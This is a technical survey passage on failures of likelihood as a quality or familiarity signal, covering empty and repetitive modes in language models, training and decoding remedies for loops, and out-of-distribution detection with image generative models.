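For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the translation model's most probable output was an empty sentence, with a log-probability of −7.91 nats. Its most probable 12-token translation, at −9.60 nats, was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." The most probable translations of a given length were nearly always grammatical and relevant when that length left room for a whole sentence, although exact search took too much computation beyond 12 tokens.

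A fixed length can't exclude every kind of degenerate text, so for larger models Yoshida and colleagues used a classifier. They ranked partial texts in a beam search by

$$\log p(y_{\le t} \mid x) + \log P\big(A = a \mid y_{\le t}, x\big)$$

where the classifier estimates the second term, the chance that the finished text will be acceptable. For a finished text, this is the same as a reward plus a likelihood penalty with a weight of 1, if the reward is the logarithm of that chance. To reject an empty answer at −8 in favour of a good one at −12, the classifier must consider the empty one more than 55 times less likely to be acceptable. Conditioning thus depends on a classifier that recognises degenerate text when it sees it.

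The paper tested this on LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, with a classifier trained on labels from a reward model. On 248 instructions, human raters preferred the guided answers 55.0% of the time and those from ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time. The paper acknowledges that the labels measured general quality, so the gain may not come only from removing degenerate text. The guided answers were also compared only with beam search, so the result doesn't show whether a conditioned mode is better than a good sample.

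The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Eikema and Aziz have strong evidence that the mode is rare, and Yoshida and colleagues show that its poor quality often comes from a small set of bad outputs that one can exclude.

How much this matters depends on the task. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared translation with grammatical error correction, where a sentence has few acceptable answers. The correction model assigned its most probable answer about 40% of the probability on average. Beams wider than ten always found that answer, and quality levelled off with wider beams instead of dropping.

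### Larger language models

Most of these results come from translation models that are small by current standards. Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on LLaMA-7B and two versions of it trained further on instructions or conversations, Alpaca and Guanaco, using 1,000 instructions as prompts.

| Model | Instructions with an empty mode | Typical probability of an empty reply | Log-probability (nats) |
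|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 70.7% | 1 in 9,100 | −9.1 |
| Alpaca | 16% | 1 in 56,000 | −10.9 |
| Guanaco | 7.7% | 1 in 400,000 | −12.9 |

When LLaMA's mode was not empty, the instruction was usually a factual question with a single answer, although some modes repeated the prompt. Alpaca's mode was a placeholder for "no output" on 46 instructions, and Guanaco's was often part of the prompt.

A designer who uses a likelihood penalty should therefore prefer a reference model trained on complete answers to one trained only to predict web text. This reduces the problem but does not solve it. Even under Guanaco, an empty reply is penalized no more than an ordinary 32-token answer with a log-probability of −0.4 nats per token. And if the policy starts out close to LLaMA-7B, it will produce an empty reply about once in 9,000 answers, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to reinforce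 it.

No study appears to have run exact search on a current large model, so it is unknown how often such a model's most probable output is empty. Later work with approximate search suggests that the general problem remains. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) reports that wider beams still lower translation quality in multilingual models, because more of the output is in the wrong language. Some of that output nearly copies the source, as in the experiments by Ott and colleagues. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, found that the best decoding method for a large language model depends on the task, the model's size and its training after pretraining.

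*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) compares two ways of scoring partial answers in a beam search. With perplexity as the score, widening the beam from one to four left a Qwen model's accuracy unchanged and lowered a Llama model's by 5.4 points and a Mistral model's by 3.9. When a reward model scored each answer's steps instead, the same change raised accuracy by 3.4, 6.2 and 8.9 points respectively. The search was otherwise the same, so the drop came from scoring by likelihood.

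## Why a repeated sentence becomes more probable

A sentence that has already appeared several times in a passage is among the most predictable text for a language model, because each copy raises the probability of the next. Researchers call this the self-reinforcement effect. It keeps greedy decoding stuck in a loop. It also makes a likelihood penalty very small for an answer that repeats itself, since dividing log-likelihood by length favours long, predictable text.

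### Copying a sentence 100 times

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect in a model with 750 million parameters, about as many as the GPT-2 that Zhang and colleagues used. They trained it on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They repeated a sentence up to 100 times and compared each token's probability with its probability in the first occurrence. With "I love oranges", for example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens.

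For each copy of the sentence, the researchers measured the average probability of its tokens and the share of tokens that were more probable than in the first occurrence. They also measured the winner rate, which is the share of tokens that were both more probable than in the first occurrence and the model's top choice at that position. A high winner rate means that greedy decoding would copy most of the sentence.

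A single earlier occurrence of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens, wherever the sentence came from. All three measures then rose almost continuously as the sentence was repeated, and eventually levelled off. They rose faster and levelled off higher for sentences that were more probable to begin with. Greedy decoding and beam search produce sentences with a high initial probability, so their output is especially prone to loops.

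People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. Only about 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103 repeat the one before, so the model is very unlikely to have learned to loop by imitating loops.

The effect is at least as strong in larger models. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA-7B repeated copies of the sentence "Answer is A", and the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Ten repeats greatly increased the average probability of a sentence in every OPT model they tested, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and in every LLaMA model, from 7 to 65 billion. Even the probability of random token strings approached 1, though it had risen much less in the model that Xu and colleagues trained. Yan and colleagues suggest that the larger models and their far larger training data explain the difference.

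The repetition doesn't have to be exact. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues kept two tokens of a random string fixed and replaced all the others at every repeat. When the two fixed tokens were adjacent, the probability of the second rose from roughly zero to about 0.4 after several repeats. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, however wide the gap. Text that keeps a frame and changes the details should therefore also become more probable as it goes on, though less so than an exact copy. In one model's greedy output, for example, a basketball player "was named" to a team on January 3, again on February 3 and again on February 5.

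### What a repeated sentence costs

As an illustration, suppose a 20-token sentence has an average log-probability of −3 nats per token the first time it appears. In every later copy, each token has a probability of 0.98, or a log-probability of about −0.02 nats. The table compares the repeated sentence with ordinary text that averages −3 nats per token throughout.

| Text | Tokens | Total log-likelihood (nats) | Average (nats per token) |
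|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence once | 20 | −60 | −3.0 |
| The sentence ten times | 200 | −63.6 | −0.32 |
| The sentence fifty times | 1,000 | −79.6 | −0.08 |
| Ordinary text | 200 | −600 | −3.0 |

The nine extra copies add 3.6 nats of negative log-probability in total, whereas 180 tokens of ordinary text would add 540. With a weight of 0.05, a penalty on the total takes 3.2 points off the ten copies and 30 points off 200 tokens of ordinary text. Each further copy lowers the reward by only 0.02 points, so a reward model that scores longer answers even slightly higher would make the copies worthwhile. But adding a copy never raises the total log-probability, so the penalty alone does not favor repetition.

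A penalty on the average does encourage repetition. With a weight of 1, the ten copies score 2.7 points higher than the sentence alone, and each further copy raises the score slightly.

In practice, a repeated sentence's probability takes a few copies to level off. If the second copy averages −0.5 nats per token and the third −0.1, the ten copies total about −75 nats, which is still only an eighth of the total for ordinary text of the same length.

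### Why models learn to copy

Copying earlier text helps a model predict what comes next, so training encourages it. Yan and colleagues counted words in an English Wikipedia corpus of 5.7 billion tokens and found that the more often a word had already appeared in a stretch of 1,024 tokens, the more likely it was to appear again. They conjecture that models learn this regularity and extend it to phrases and whole sentences, though they counted only single words.

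Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, tested how much copying helps a model predict text. They classified 300 repeated word pairs from Wikitext-103. About half were grammatical, involving words such as determiners and conjunctions, about a quarter related to the text's theme, and the rest were phrases with few alternatives, such as "pair of". They then hid each pair's earlier occurrence from the model's attention, the mechanism through which it uses previous tokens. The probability of the theme words fell noticeably, while that of the other words barely changed. For example, an article about generals' uniforms mentions generals repeatedly, so a model predicts the word better when it can attend to earlier mentions.

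Copying is also useful when a prompt contains worked examples. Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B example questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and masked the questions and answer options in the examples. The model was just as likely to reply with one of the letters A to D. Replacing the repeated parts, such as the option letters and the word "Answer:", made it much less likely to do so.

Researchers disagree about whether the training objective or the training data contributes more to loops. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, blame the objective. Under greedy decoding, 43% of the phrases in their model's continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. Even when the model was predicting the next word of human text, its top choice had appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual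 next word. They argue that likelihood training puts too little emphasis on which token ranks first, and that it never trains the model on its own continuations, where small errors build up.

Li and colleagues attribute repetitive output to repetition in the training data. They sorted each of five datasets by how often its texts repeated two-word phrases, split it into six parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text and amplified the repetition more than tenfold. The parts may have differed in subject or style, so this correlation alone is weak evidence that repetition was the cause.

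Their second experiment is more convincing. During training, they randomly hid repeated phrases from the model's attention, which they call repetition dropout. On Wikitext-103, the share of repeated two-word phrases in greedy output fell from 47.05% to 9.78%, compared with 3.56% in human text. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered it only to 38.33%. Since the models with repetition dropout were also trained to maximize likelihood, that objective can't be enough on its own to cause severe looping.

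Repetition dropout raised perplexity on human text from 21.98 to 28.26, an increase in loss of about 0.25 nats per token. Both explanations are probably partly right, because likelihood training rewards whatever predicts the next token, and copying predicts it well in repetitive text. This also makes the problem hard to remove, since a model that copied less would usually predict ordinary text less well.

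### Different mechanisms behind the same loop

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, looked for different causes of repetition inside Pythia, a family of openly available base models. They had the 1.4-billion-parameter model continue the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences by greedy decoding, and about 82% of the continuations fell into a loop. For each loop, they wrote a second prompt containing only the looping text, written twice. The model produced the same loop from both prompts, so any internal difference must come from how the loop began.

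After ordinary text, the model gave the looping tokens a high probability from the start. After the bare copies, the probability began much lower and rose steeply over the first few cycles. Part of this gap may come from selection, because the ordinary prompts were included only if they led to a loop.

The attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism, also behaved differently in the two cases. Two heads supported copying in both. After ordinary text, most of the other heads contributed a little to the loop. After the bare copies, a few heads accounted for most of the repetition, while some made other tokens more likely. Mahaut and Franzon conclude that at least two partly independent mechanisms sustain repetition, and that a fix for one may not stop the other.

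Nucleus sampling did little to prevent repetition in these models. When it drew from tokens covering less than half of the probability, nearly all outputs still contained a repeated cycle, though often not the same one as in the greedy output.

### Training against repetition

Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues proposed, lowers the probability of chosen bad tokens directly. For each bad token $c$ at step $t$, it adds this term to the training loss:

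$$-\log\big(1 - p(c \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

The unlikelihood term is 2.30 when the model gives the bad token a probability of 0.9, and 0.11 when the probability is 0.1. In the token-level version, the bad tokens are all tokens already in the context except the correct next token. In the sequence-level version, the model writes a continuation by greedy decoding, and the loss lowers the probability of every token in a repeated phrase.

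Welleck and colleagues used both versions and reduced the share of repeated four-word phrases in greedy output from 44.2% to 5.8%, compared with 0.6% in human text. Perplexity rose slightly, from 25.64 to 26.72. With beam search, crowdworkers preferred the resulting text to the ordinary model's in 82% of comparisons.

Xu and colleagues aimed at self-reinforcement itself with a method called DITTO. It builds artificial training text by repeating a real sentence until it fills the model's input, then trains the model to give each copy a lower probability than the one before. If $p_n$ is the probability of a token in copy $n$ and $\lambda$ is a decay factor, the loss for that token is

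$$-\log\big(1 - |p_n - \lambda\, p_{n-1}|\big)$$

Training treats $p_{n-1}$ as a fixed number, so the loss is lowest when $p_n$ equals $\lambda p_{n-1}$. Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for open-ended text, so a token with a probability of 0.4 in one copy has a target of 0.2 in the next. They alternated this loss with ordinary training so that the model could still learn useful repetition, such as repeating names.

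The table gives their results for greedy continuations of 100 words on Wikitext-103.

| Training | Repeated four-word phrases | Repeated sentences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 44.20% | 14.50% | 25.68 |
| Unlikelihood, token level | 28.30% | 7.40% | 26.98 |
| Unlikelihood, both levels | 7.60% | 0.05% | 25.95 |
| DITTO | 22.00% | 2.85% | 24.33 |
| Human text | 1.10% | 0.01% | |

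Unlikelihood training at both levels removed the most repetition, but Xu and colleagues report that its continuations often had little to do with the prompt. Their raters preferred DITTO's text to those continuations 65% of the time, and to the ordinary model's text under greedy decoding 84% of the time.

When the 100-copy test was repeated on these models, the probability of a repeated sentence still rose almost monotonically with each copy after unlikelihood training, but fell rapidly after DITTO. Unlikelihood training did make the model less likely to start a loop, but the 100-copy result matters more for a likelihood penalty. A reference model only scores what the policy has written, so its score for a loop depends on the probability it gives each new copy.

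If a model met DITTO's target exactly, the 20-token sentence repeated ten times would have a log-likelihood of about −1,224 nats instead of −63.6, and the penalty would be twice as large as for ordinary text. This is an idealised figure, and Xu and colleagues did not try their model as a reference in reward learning. DITTO also needs long examples. When the team limited the artificial text to 150 tokens, self-reinforcement gradually returned in longer passages.

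DITTO's reliability is unclear. In tests by Li and colleagues, it reduced the rate of repeated four-word phrases only from 32.64% to 28.34%, while Xu and colleagues had halved the rate. The two teams used different models and prompts, and neither paper explains the gap.

### Loops in current models

Larger base models write fewer loops, but size alone doesn't remove them. Li and colleagues found that repetition in greedy output dropped sharply as OPT models grew to 6.7 billion parameters but fell little beyond that size, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself often. This is compatible with the strong self-reinforcement in larger models, because a model can start loops less often and still tend to continue them once they start.

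Training on instructions reduces repetition if the instruction data contains little of it. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters repeated 47.79% of its two-word phrases before such training and 15.08% after training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. When Li and colleagues instead used more repetitive instruction data built from Wikitext-103, the share rose to 54.10%. A designer choosing a reference model should therefore also check how repetitive its later training data was.

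Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025), in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty*, say that recent leading chat models mostly no longer need special measures against repetition, even under greedy decoding. The paper still mentions loops in deployed products such as Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. Open reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, have more trouble with repetition. For DeepSeek's R1 and Qwen's QwQ, the usual advice is to set the temperature to at least 0.5 to 0.7 to prevent loops.

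The self-reinforcement effect explains why low temperatures are risky. Suppose that at each step the next token of a loop has a probability of 0.98 and a single alternative has 0.02. At temperature 1, the sampler would leave the loop after about 50 tokens on average. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds of staying, from 49 to 1 to about 2,400 to 1, so the sampler would stay for about 2,400 tokens.

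The usual remedies lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. A repetition penalty deducts the same amount however often a token has occurred, while a frequency penalty deducts more with each occurrence. In a chain of thought thousands of tokens long, a frequency penalty eventually suppresses spaces, full stops and other common tokens, and the text becomes incoherent.

The LZ penalty that Ginart and colleagues propose applies to repeated phrases instead. It borrows from a family of compression algorithms, used in gzip, that replace a repeated passage with a pointer to its earlier occurrence. At each step, it estimates how many bits the compressor would need to encode each possible next token, given the recent text. A token that would extend a repeated phrase needs few bits, and one absent from the previous 512 tokens needs about 17. The method multiplies these bit counts by 0.15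 and adds them to the model's scores, which lowers the odds of continuing a repeated phrase by a factor of up to about 15 relative to a new token. Under greedy decoding, that is not enough to replace a token with a probability of 0.98, so the penalty presumably works by stopping loops early.

Ginart and colleagues tested the LZ penalty on QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, using science and mathematics questions. At low temperatures, the best repetition penalty still left loops in up to about 4% of answers. The LZ penalty left practically none and did not lower the benchmark scores. However, it changes only how the model samples text and leaves the model's own probabilities the same, so a loop would be just as probable if the model served as the reference in reward learning.

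Loops are more common in some specialised uses. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested models on transcribing images of 496 document pages in Brazilian Portuguese. It counted an output as a loop if it contained repeated text and reached the length limit. Qwen3-VL-8B looped on 5.65% of pages, DeepSeek-OCR on 21.98% and Google's gemma-3-4b-it on 33.96%. Loops also waste computing power, because the model keeps generating until it reaches the limit.

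Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, reduced the rate of looping outputs. The rejected answers were looping outputs wherever possible. The rate fell from 16.13% to 4.03% in a Gemma model already trained on correct transcriptions, and from 1.61% to 0.20%, or from eight pages to one, in a smaller model built for reading documents. Training on correct transcriptions alone sometimes made loops more frequent. It raised the rate for Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 0.60% to 3.23%, even though the transcriptions became much more accurate.

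Cardoso and colleagues work for the company that makes the DharmaOCR models, and they tested one language and one task. They compared their models with commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but report no loop rates for the commercial models.

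## Image models that find unfamiliar images more likely

A likelihood penalty assumes that a model gives unfamiliar input a low probability. Researchers have examined this assumption most closely in image models, where it fails even when nobody searches for high-probability inputs. An image model can assign higher probability to a whole collection of ordinary photographs it wasn't trained on than to its own training data.

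### House numbers and horses

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained models on one collection of small images and scored images from another. In the best-known case, they trained on CIFAR-10, which has colour photographs of things like dogs, trucks and horses, and scored images from SVHN, which has photographs of house numbers. The models gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than their training photographs.

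The team found this in three families of model. PixelCNN predicts an image one pixel value at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it, and its likelihood is only an approximation. Glow is a flow, an invertible function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers of the same size, which training fits to a Gaussian distribution $p_z$. Its likelihood is exact:

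$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \det \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x} \right|$$

The second term, the volume term, accounts for how much $f$ stretches space around $x$. Glow treats pixel values as continuous, so $p(x)$ is a density, which is probability per unit of volume.

Researchers report image likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of values in the image. A lower figure means a more likely image. The table gives Glow's averages.

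| Images scored | Glow trained on FashionMNIST (clothing) | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 (objects) |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2.902 | 3.386 |
| New images from the same collection | 2.958 | 3.464 |
| Unfamiliar collection | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| A single colour | 0.339 (black) | 0.589 (grey) |
| Random pixels | 8.686 | 15.773 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the average log-likelihood of an SVHN house-number image is about 3,300 bits higher than that of a new CIFAR-10 photograph. The whole distribution of SVHN scores is shifted toward higher likelihood, so a few unusual images don't explain the gap.

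Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, also gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CelebA. When trained on the varied photographs of ImageNet, it gave SVHN much higher likelihoods than ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 slightly higher ones. The effect didn't occur in reverse. Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 lower likelihoods than SVHN, and Glow trained on MNIST gave FashionMNIST lower likelihoods than MNIST. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early didn't help, and neither did averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models.

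### Same mean, smaller variance

The volume term looked like the culprit at first, because it was what put SVHN ahead in Glow. The team therefore trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, and SVHN still came out ahead. This version is simple enough to analyse. If the two collections have the same average image, the gap in average log-likelihood is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{SVHN}}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{CIFAR}}[\log p(x)] \approx \frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \sum_{c} \alpha_c^2 \big(V_c^{\text{CIFAR}} - V_c^{\text{SVHN}}\big)$$

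Here $V_c$ is the variance of the pixel values in colour channel $c$, summed over positions, $\alpha_c$ depends on the model's weights, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the Gaussian. The values of $V_c$ are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. CIFAR-10 has the larger variance in every channel and a square can't be negative, so the formula gives SVHN the higher likelihood whatever weights the model learns.

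The same thing happens with a plain Gaussian. Suppose it perfectly fits training values with mean 0 and variance 1. Unfamiliar values with mean 0 and variance 0.25 tend to lie closer to the peak, so their average log-density is 0.375 nats higher. Over 3,072 independent values, the difference adds up to 1,152 nats.

Two predictions of this explanation also held up. Moving pixel values toward mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. ImageNet has the largest variance of the collections tested, and a model trained on it assigned higher likelihood to the others. But the formula is a rough approximation. The average images are only roughly equal, differing by up to 38 on a scale of 0 to 255 at some positions, and the derivation covers constant-volume flows, not PixelCNN or VAEs. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude more generally that the models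 seem to capture low-level statistics and not what an image depicts.

### High density with almost no probability

The region around a point of very high density can hold almost no probability. Similarly, all heads is the most likely single sequence from a coin biased towards heads, but it almost never occurs in a long run of flips. For a Gaussian with 3,072 independent values of variance 1, the density is highest at the centre. But a sample's squared distance from the centre averages 3,072, so nearly all samples lie in a thin shell with a radius of about 55.4, where the log-density is about 1,536 nats lower.

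In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) conjecture that house numbers similarly have a high density but lie outside the typical set. As evidence, they note that the CIFAR-10 model never generates anything resembling a house number. Likewise, an all-black image had the highest density of any input they gave the FashionMNIST model, but the model never produces one.

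If this is right, a detector should flag likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. Their typicality test takes a batch of $M$ images and flags it as unfamiliar if

$$\left| -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(x_m) - \hat{H} \right| > \epsilon$$

where $\hat{H}$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. To choose $\epsilon$, the team drew random batches of familiar images that the model had not trained on, computed the left-hand side for each, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile.

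With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. With Glow trained on ImageNet, it flagged only 2% of CIFAR-10 batches of two and 74% of batches of 25. In other cases the test failed completely, and no threshold on likelihood could separate the familiar images from the unfamiliar ones. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave almost the same spread of likelihoods to NotMNIST, a collection of images of letters, as to FashionMNIST, and the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25. For Glow trained on celebrity faces, the average likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to the training average than the average likelihood of new faces was.

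Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, doubt that typicality is the only explanation. They found that Glow doesn't place its own training images in the shell where a Gaussian's samples lie. The average distances from the centre for CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA ranged from 42 to 54, all less than the shell's radius of 55.4. They measure detection with AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a lower score means that familiar images tend to be rated as more unfamiliar. Distance from the shell scored 0.744 for SVHN, but 0.229 for CelebA and 0.123 for ImageNet.

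They also tried a score called WAIC, which averages the log-likelihood over several independently trained models $\theta$ and subtracts how much the models disagree:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

WAIC should not detect images that are merely too close to the peak, since in a toy experiment with Gaussians it was highest at the centre, as likelihood is. Yet with five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of 1.000 on SVHN, compared with 0.075 for likelihood, because the likelihoods of house numbers varied more between models. If this holds, the high likelihoods come partly from errors that differ from one model to the next. However, Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the result. In their ensemble, the WAIC scores of SVHN matched or exceeded those of CIFAR-10, even after they copied two of the training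 choices that had differed from their own. The distances from the shell are therefore better evidence against a pure typicality account than WAIC is.

### Simple images

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, argue that some unfamiliar images get high likelihoods because they are simple. They scored twelve image collections with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Single-colour images had the highest likelihood, followed by characters, digits and clothing on empty backgrounds, and random noise had the lowest. In a controlled test, they averaged the pixels of noise images over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour, and the likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew.

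To measure complexity, they compressed each image with a lossless format such as PNG and divided the compressed size in bits by the number of values in the image. The result, $L(x)$, had a correlation of −0.90 to −0.96 with the log-likelihood for models trained on CIFAR-10, and −0.75 to −0.78 for models trained on FashionMNIST. Some correlation is expected, because the negative base-2 log-likelihood of an image is the number of bits that an ideal compressor built on the model would need. A general image compressor and a compressor built on a CIFAR-10 model would mostly give short codes to the same images.

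The correction subtracts one from the other, with both in bits per dimension:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

A higher $S$ means a more unfamiliar image. For example, suppose a house number takes 2.4 bits per dimension under the model and 2.2 under the compressor, while an object photograph takes 3.5 and 4.0. The house number has the higher likelihood, but its $S$ is 0.2 and the photograph's is −0.5, because the model uses fewer bits than the compressor only on the kind of image it was trained on.

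The table gives AUROC for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The two-sided column scores each image by the distance between its log-likelihood and the average, a single-image version of the typicality test.

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Two-sided | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 0.024 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.736 |
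| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.689 | 0.931 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The two-sided score works when the unfamiliar images are much simpler than the training images, and does worse than guessing on celebrity faces, whose likelihoods are unremarkable. The complexity correction is better on every row where there is room to improve. It is weaker with PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, where it reached only 0.535 on CIFAR-100 and lowered the score on TinyImageNet from 0.642 to 0.589. (Both collections share some subjects with CIFAR-10, so they aren't entirely unfamiliar.)

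The result can also depend heavily on the compressor. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for MNIST was 0.997 with the FLIF format, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. Someone who doesn't know what unfamiliar images to expect can't check which format to use, although the strongest compressor was usually a good choice.

Serrà and colleagues also compare their score with earlier methods, but the comparison is unfair to the typicality test. They list the test's results, 0.140 for MNIST and 0.420 for SVHN, among AUROC figures, but these are the shares of two-image batches that the test flagged at its fixed threshold.

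### Subtracting a background model

The compressor can be replaced by a second trained model. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the background of an image dominates its likelihood. Under a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, the log-likelihood rose with the share of black pixels, and digits have a lot of black around them. Their remedy is to train a background model $p_b$ on copies of the training images with random perturbations, which leave the background statistics mostly intact but damage the objects. The score is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

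$$\mathrm{LR}(x) = \log p(x) - \log p_b(x)$$

A low score means an unfamiliar image. Both models predict black pixels easily, so the contributions of those pixels cancel, and the score measures how much better the main model predicts the object than the other model does. The AUROC for MNIST rose from 0.091 to 0.996.

*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) points out that the ratio and the complexity correction both compare the model with a stand-in for the distribution of unfamiliar images. For the complexity correction, the stand-in gives each image a probability proportional to $2^{-L(x)}$, where $L(x)$ is the compressed length of the whole image. How well each test works depends on whether its stand-in resembles the unfamiliar images that turn up in practice.

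*Resultant* (2024) makes this precise. The ratio widens the average gap between familiar and unfamiliar images, compared with likelihood alone, by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{unfamiliar}}[\log p_b(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}[\log p_b(x)]$$

Subtracting the background model's log-likelihood therefore helps only if that model also assigns higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images. When it correctly assigns them low likelihood, the subtraction discards good evidence that they are unfamiliar.

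Some image models do assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images in practice. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports the following AUROC figures for a VAE trained on FashionMNIST. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Complexity correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
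| SVHN | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| LSUN | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

Both corrections fix the MNIST case, but each fails on a case that likelihood alone got right. For example, noise is very improbable under the VAE, but it also takes many bits to compress, so the subtraction removes most of the difference. A designer could flag an image if either the raw likelihood or the corrected score looks bad, but this would cause more false alarms.

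### Errors in the fitted model

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the high likelihoods of unfamiliar images come from estimation error, and that a tiny error is enough to produce them. A distribution of animal and vehicle photographs should give house numbers almost no density, so a perfect model would give them a low likelihood. The typical-set account requires house numbers to lie where the true distribution of the training data has high density.

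An image model can assign higher likelihoods to house numbers than to object photographs while giving house numbers only a tiny share of its total probability. Trained on SVHN, Glow needs 2.057 bits per dimension for new house numbers, or about 6,300 bits per image. Trained on CIFAR-10, it needs about 10,600 bits for a new CIFAR-10 photograph. A model that behaved like the CIFAR-10 model but gave a $2^{-1000}$ share of its probability to the SVHN model would never generate a house number in practice, and its training loss would be practically unchanged. Yet it would need at most about 7,300 bits for a house number, far fewer than for an object photograph and about as many as the real CIFAR-10 model needs.

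The explanations therefore conflict less than they seem to. Such a small error is enough only because images of house numbers are simpler and take fewer bits to begin with. The error also creates a region with high density but almost no total probability, much as in the typical-set account. The explanations differ on whether that region exists in the real distribution or only in the model.

The evidence is mixed on whether the error varies between trained models or is shared by the whole family. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) argues that many different models fit the same training data, so any single model's likelihoods are unreliable on other data. If so, separately trained models should disagree about unfamiliar images. Choi and colleagues found this disagreement, but Nalisnick and colleagues did not. For constant-volume flows,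 the variance formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the weights. An ensemble would not remove that error, because every model in the family shares it.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that no detector is guaranteed to beat chance without an assumption about which unfamiliar data matter. This is consistent with the uneven results of the ratio and the complexity correction, each of which relies on such an assumption through its stand-in.

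### Coordinates and dimension

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, raise the more basic objection that even an exactly correct density is a poor measure of familiarity, because it depends on how the data are represented. Suppose a brightness value $x$ between 0 and 1 has density $2x$, so bright values are denser than dark ones. If a file format stores the same images using $y = x^3$ instead, the density of $y$ is $2x / 3x^2 = 2/(3x)$, and dark values are denser.

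Whether an image has low density therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. This doesn't explain why models assign higher density to images of house numbers in the usual coordinates, or why they do so consistently. But it is a reason to favour the likelihood ratio, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. The result of the two-sided typicality test, by contrast, can change with the coordinates.

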